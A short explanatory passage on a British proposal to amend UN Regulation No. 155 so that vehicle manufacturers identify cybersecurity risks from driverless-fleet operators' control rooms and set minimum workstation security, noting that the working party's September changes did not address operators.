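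The British proposal concerns companies that run driverless fleets. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises the argument from April. No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but fleet operators are customers. No. 185 will allow operators to shut down the driving system remotely, so an intruder in an operator's control room could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The United Kingdom wants manufacturers to identify these risks and tell operators the minimum security their workstations need, possibly through an addition to Annex 5.

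If an operator can lower a speed limit for every car from its control room, as with the fixed limit of 30 for the village street, an intruder may be able to raise one without putting tape on a sign. The working party adopted several changes to No. 155 at its September session, but GlobalAutoRegs lists none that concern operators.
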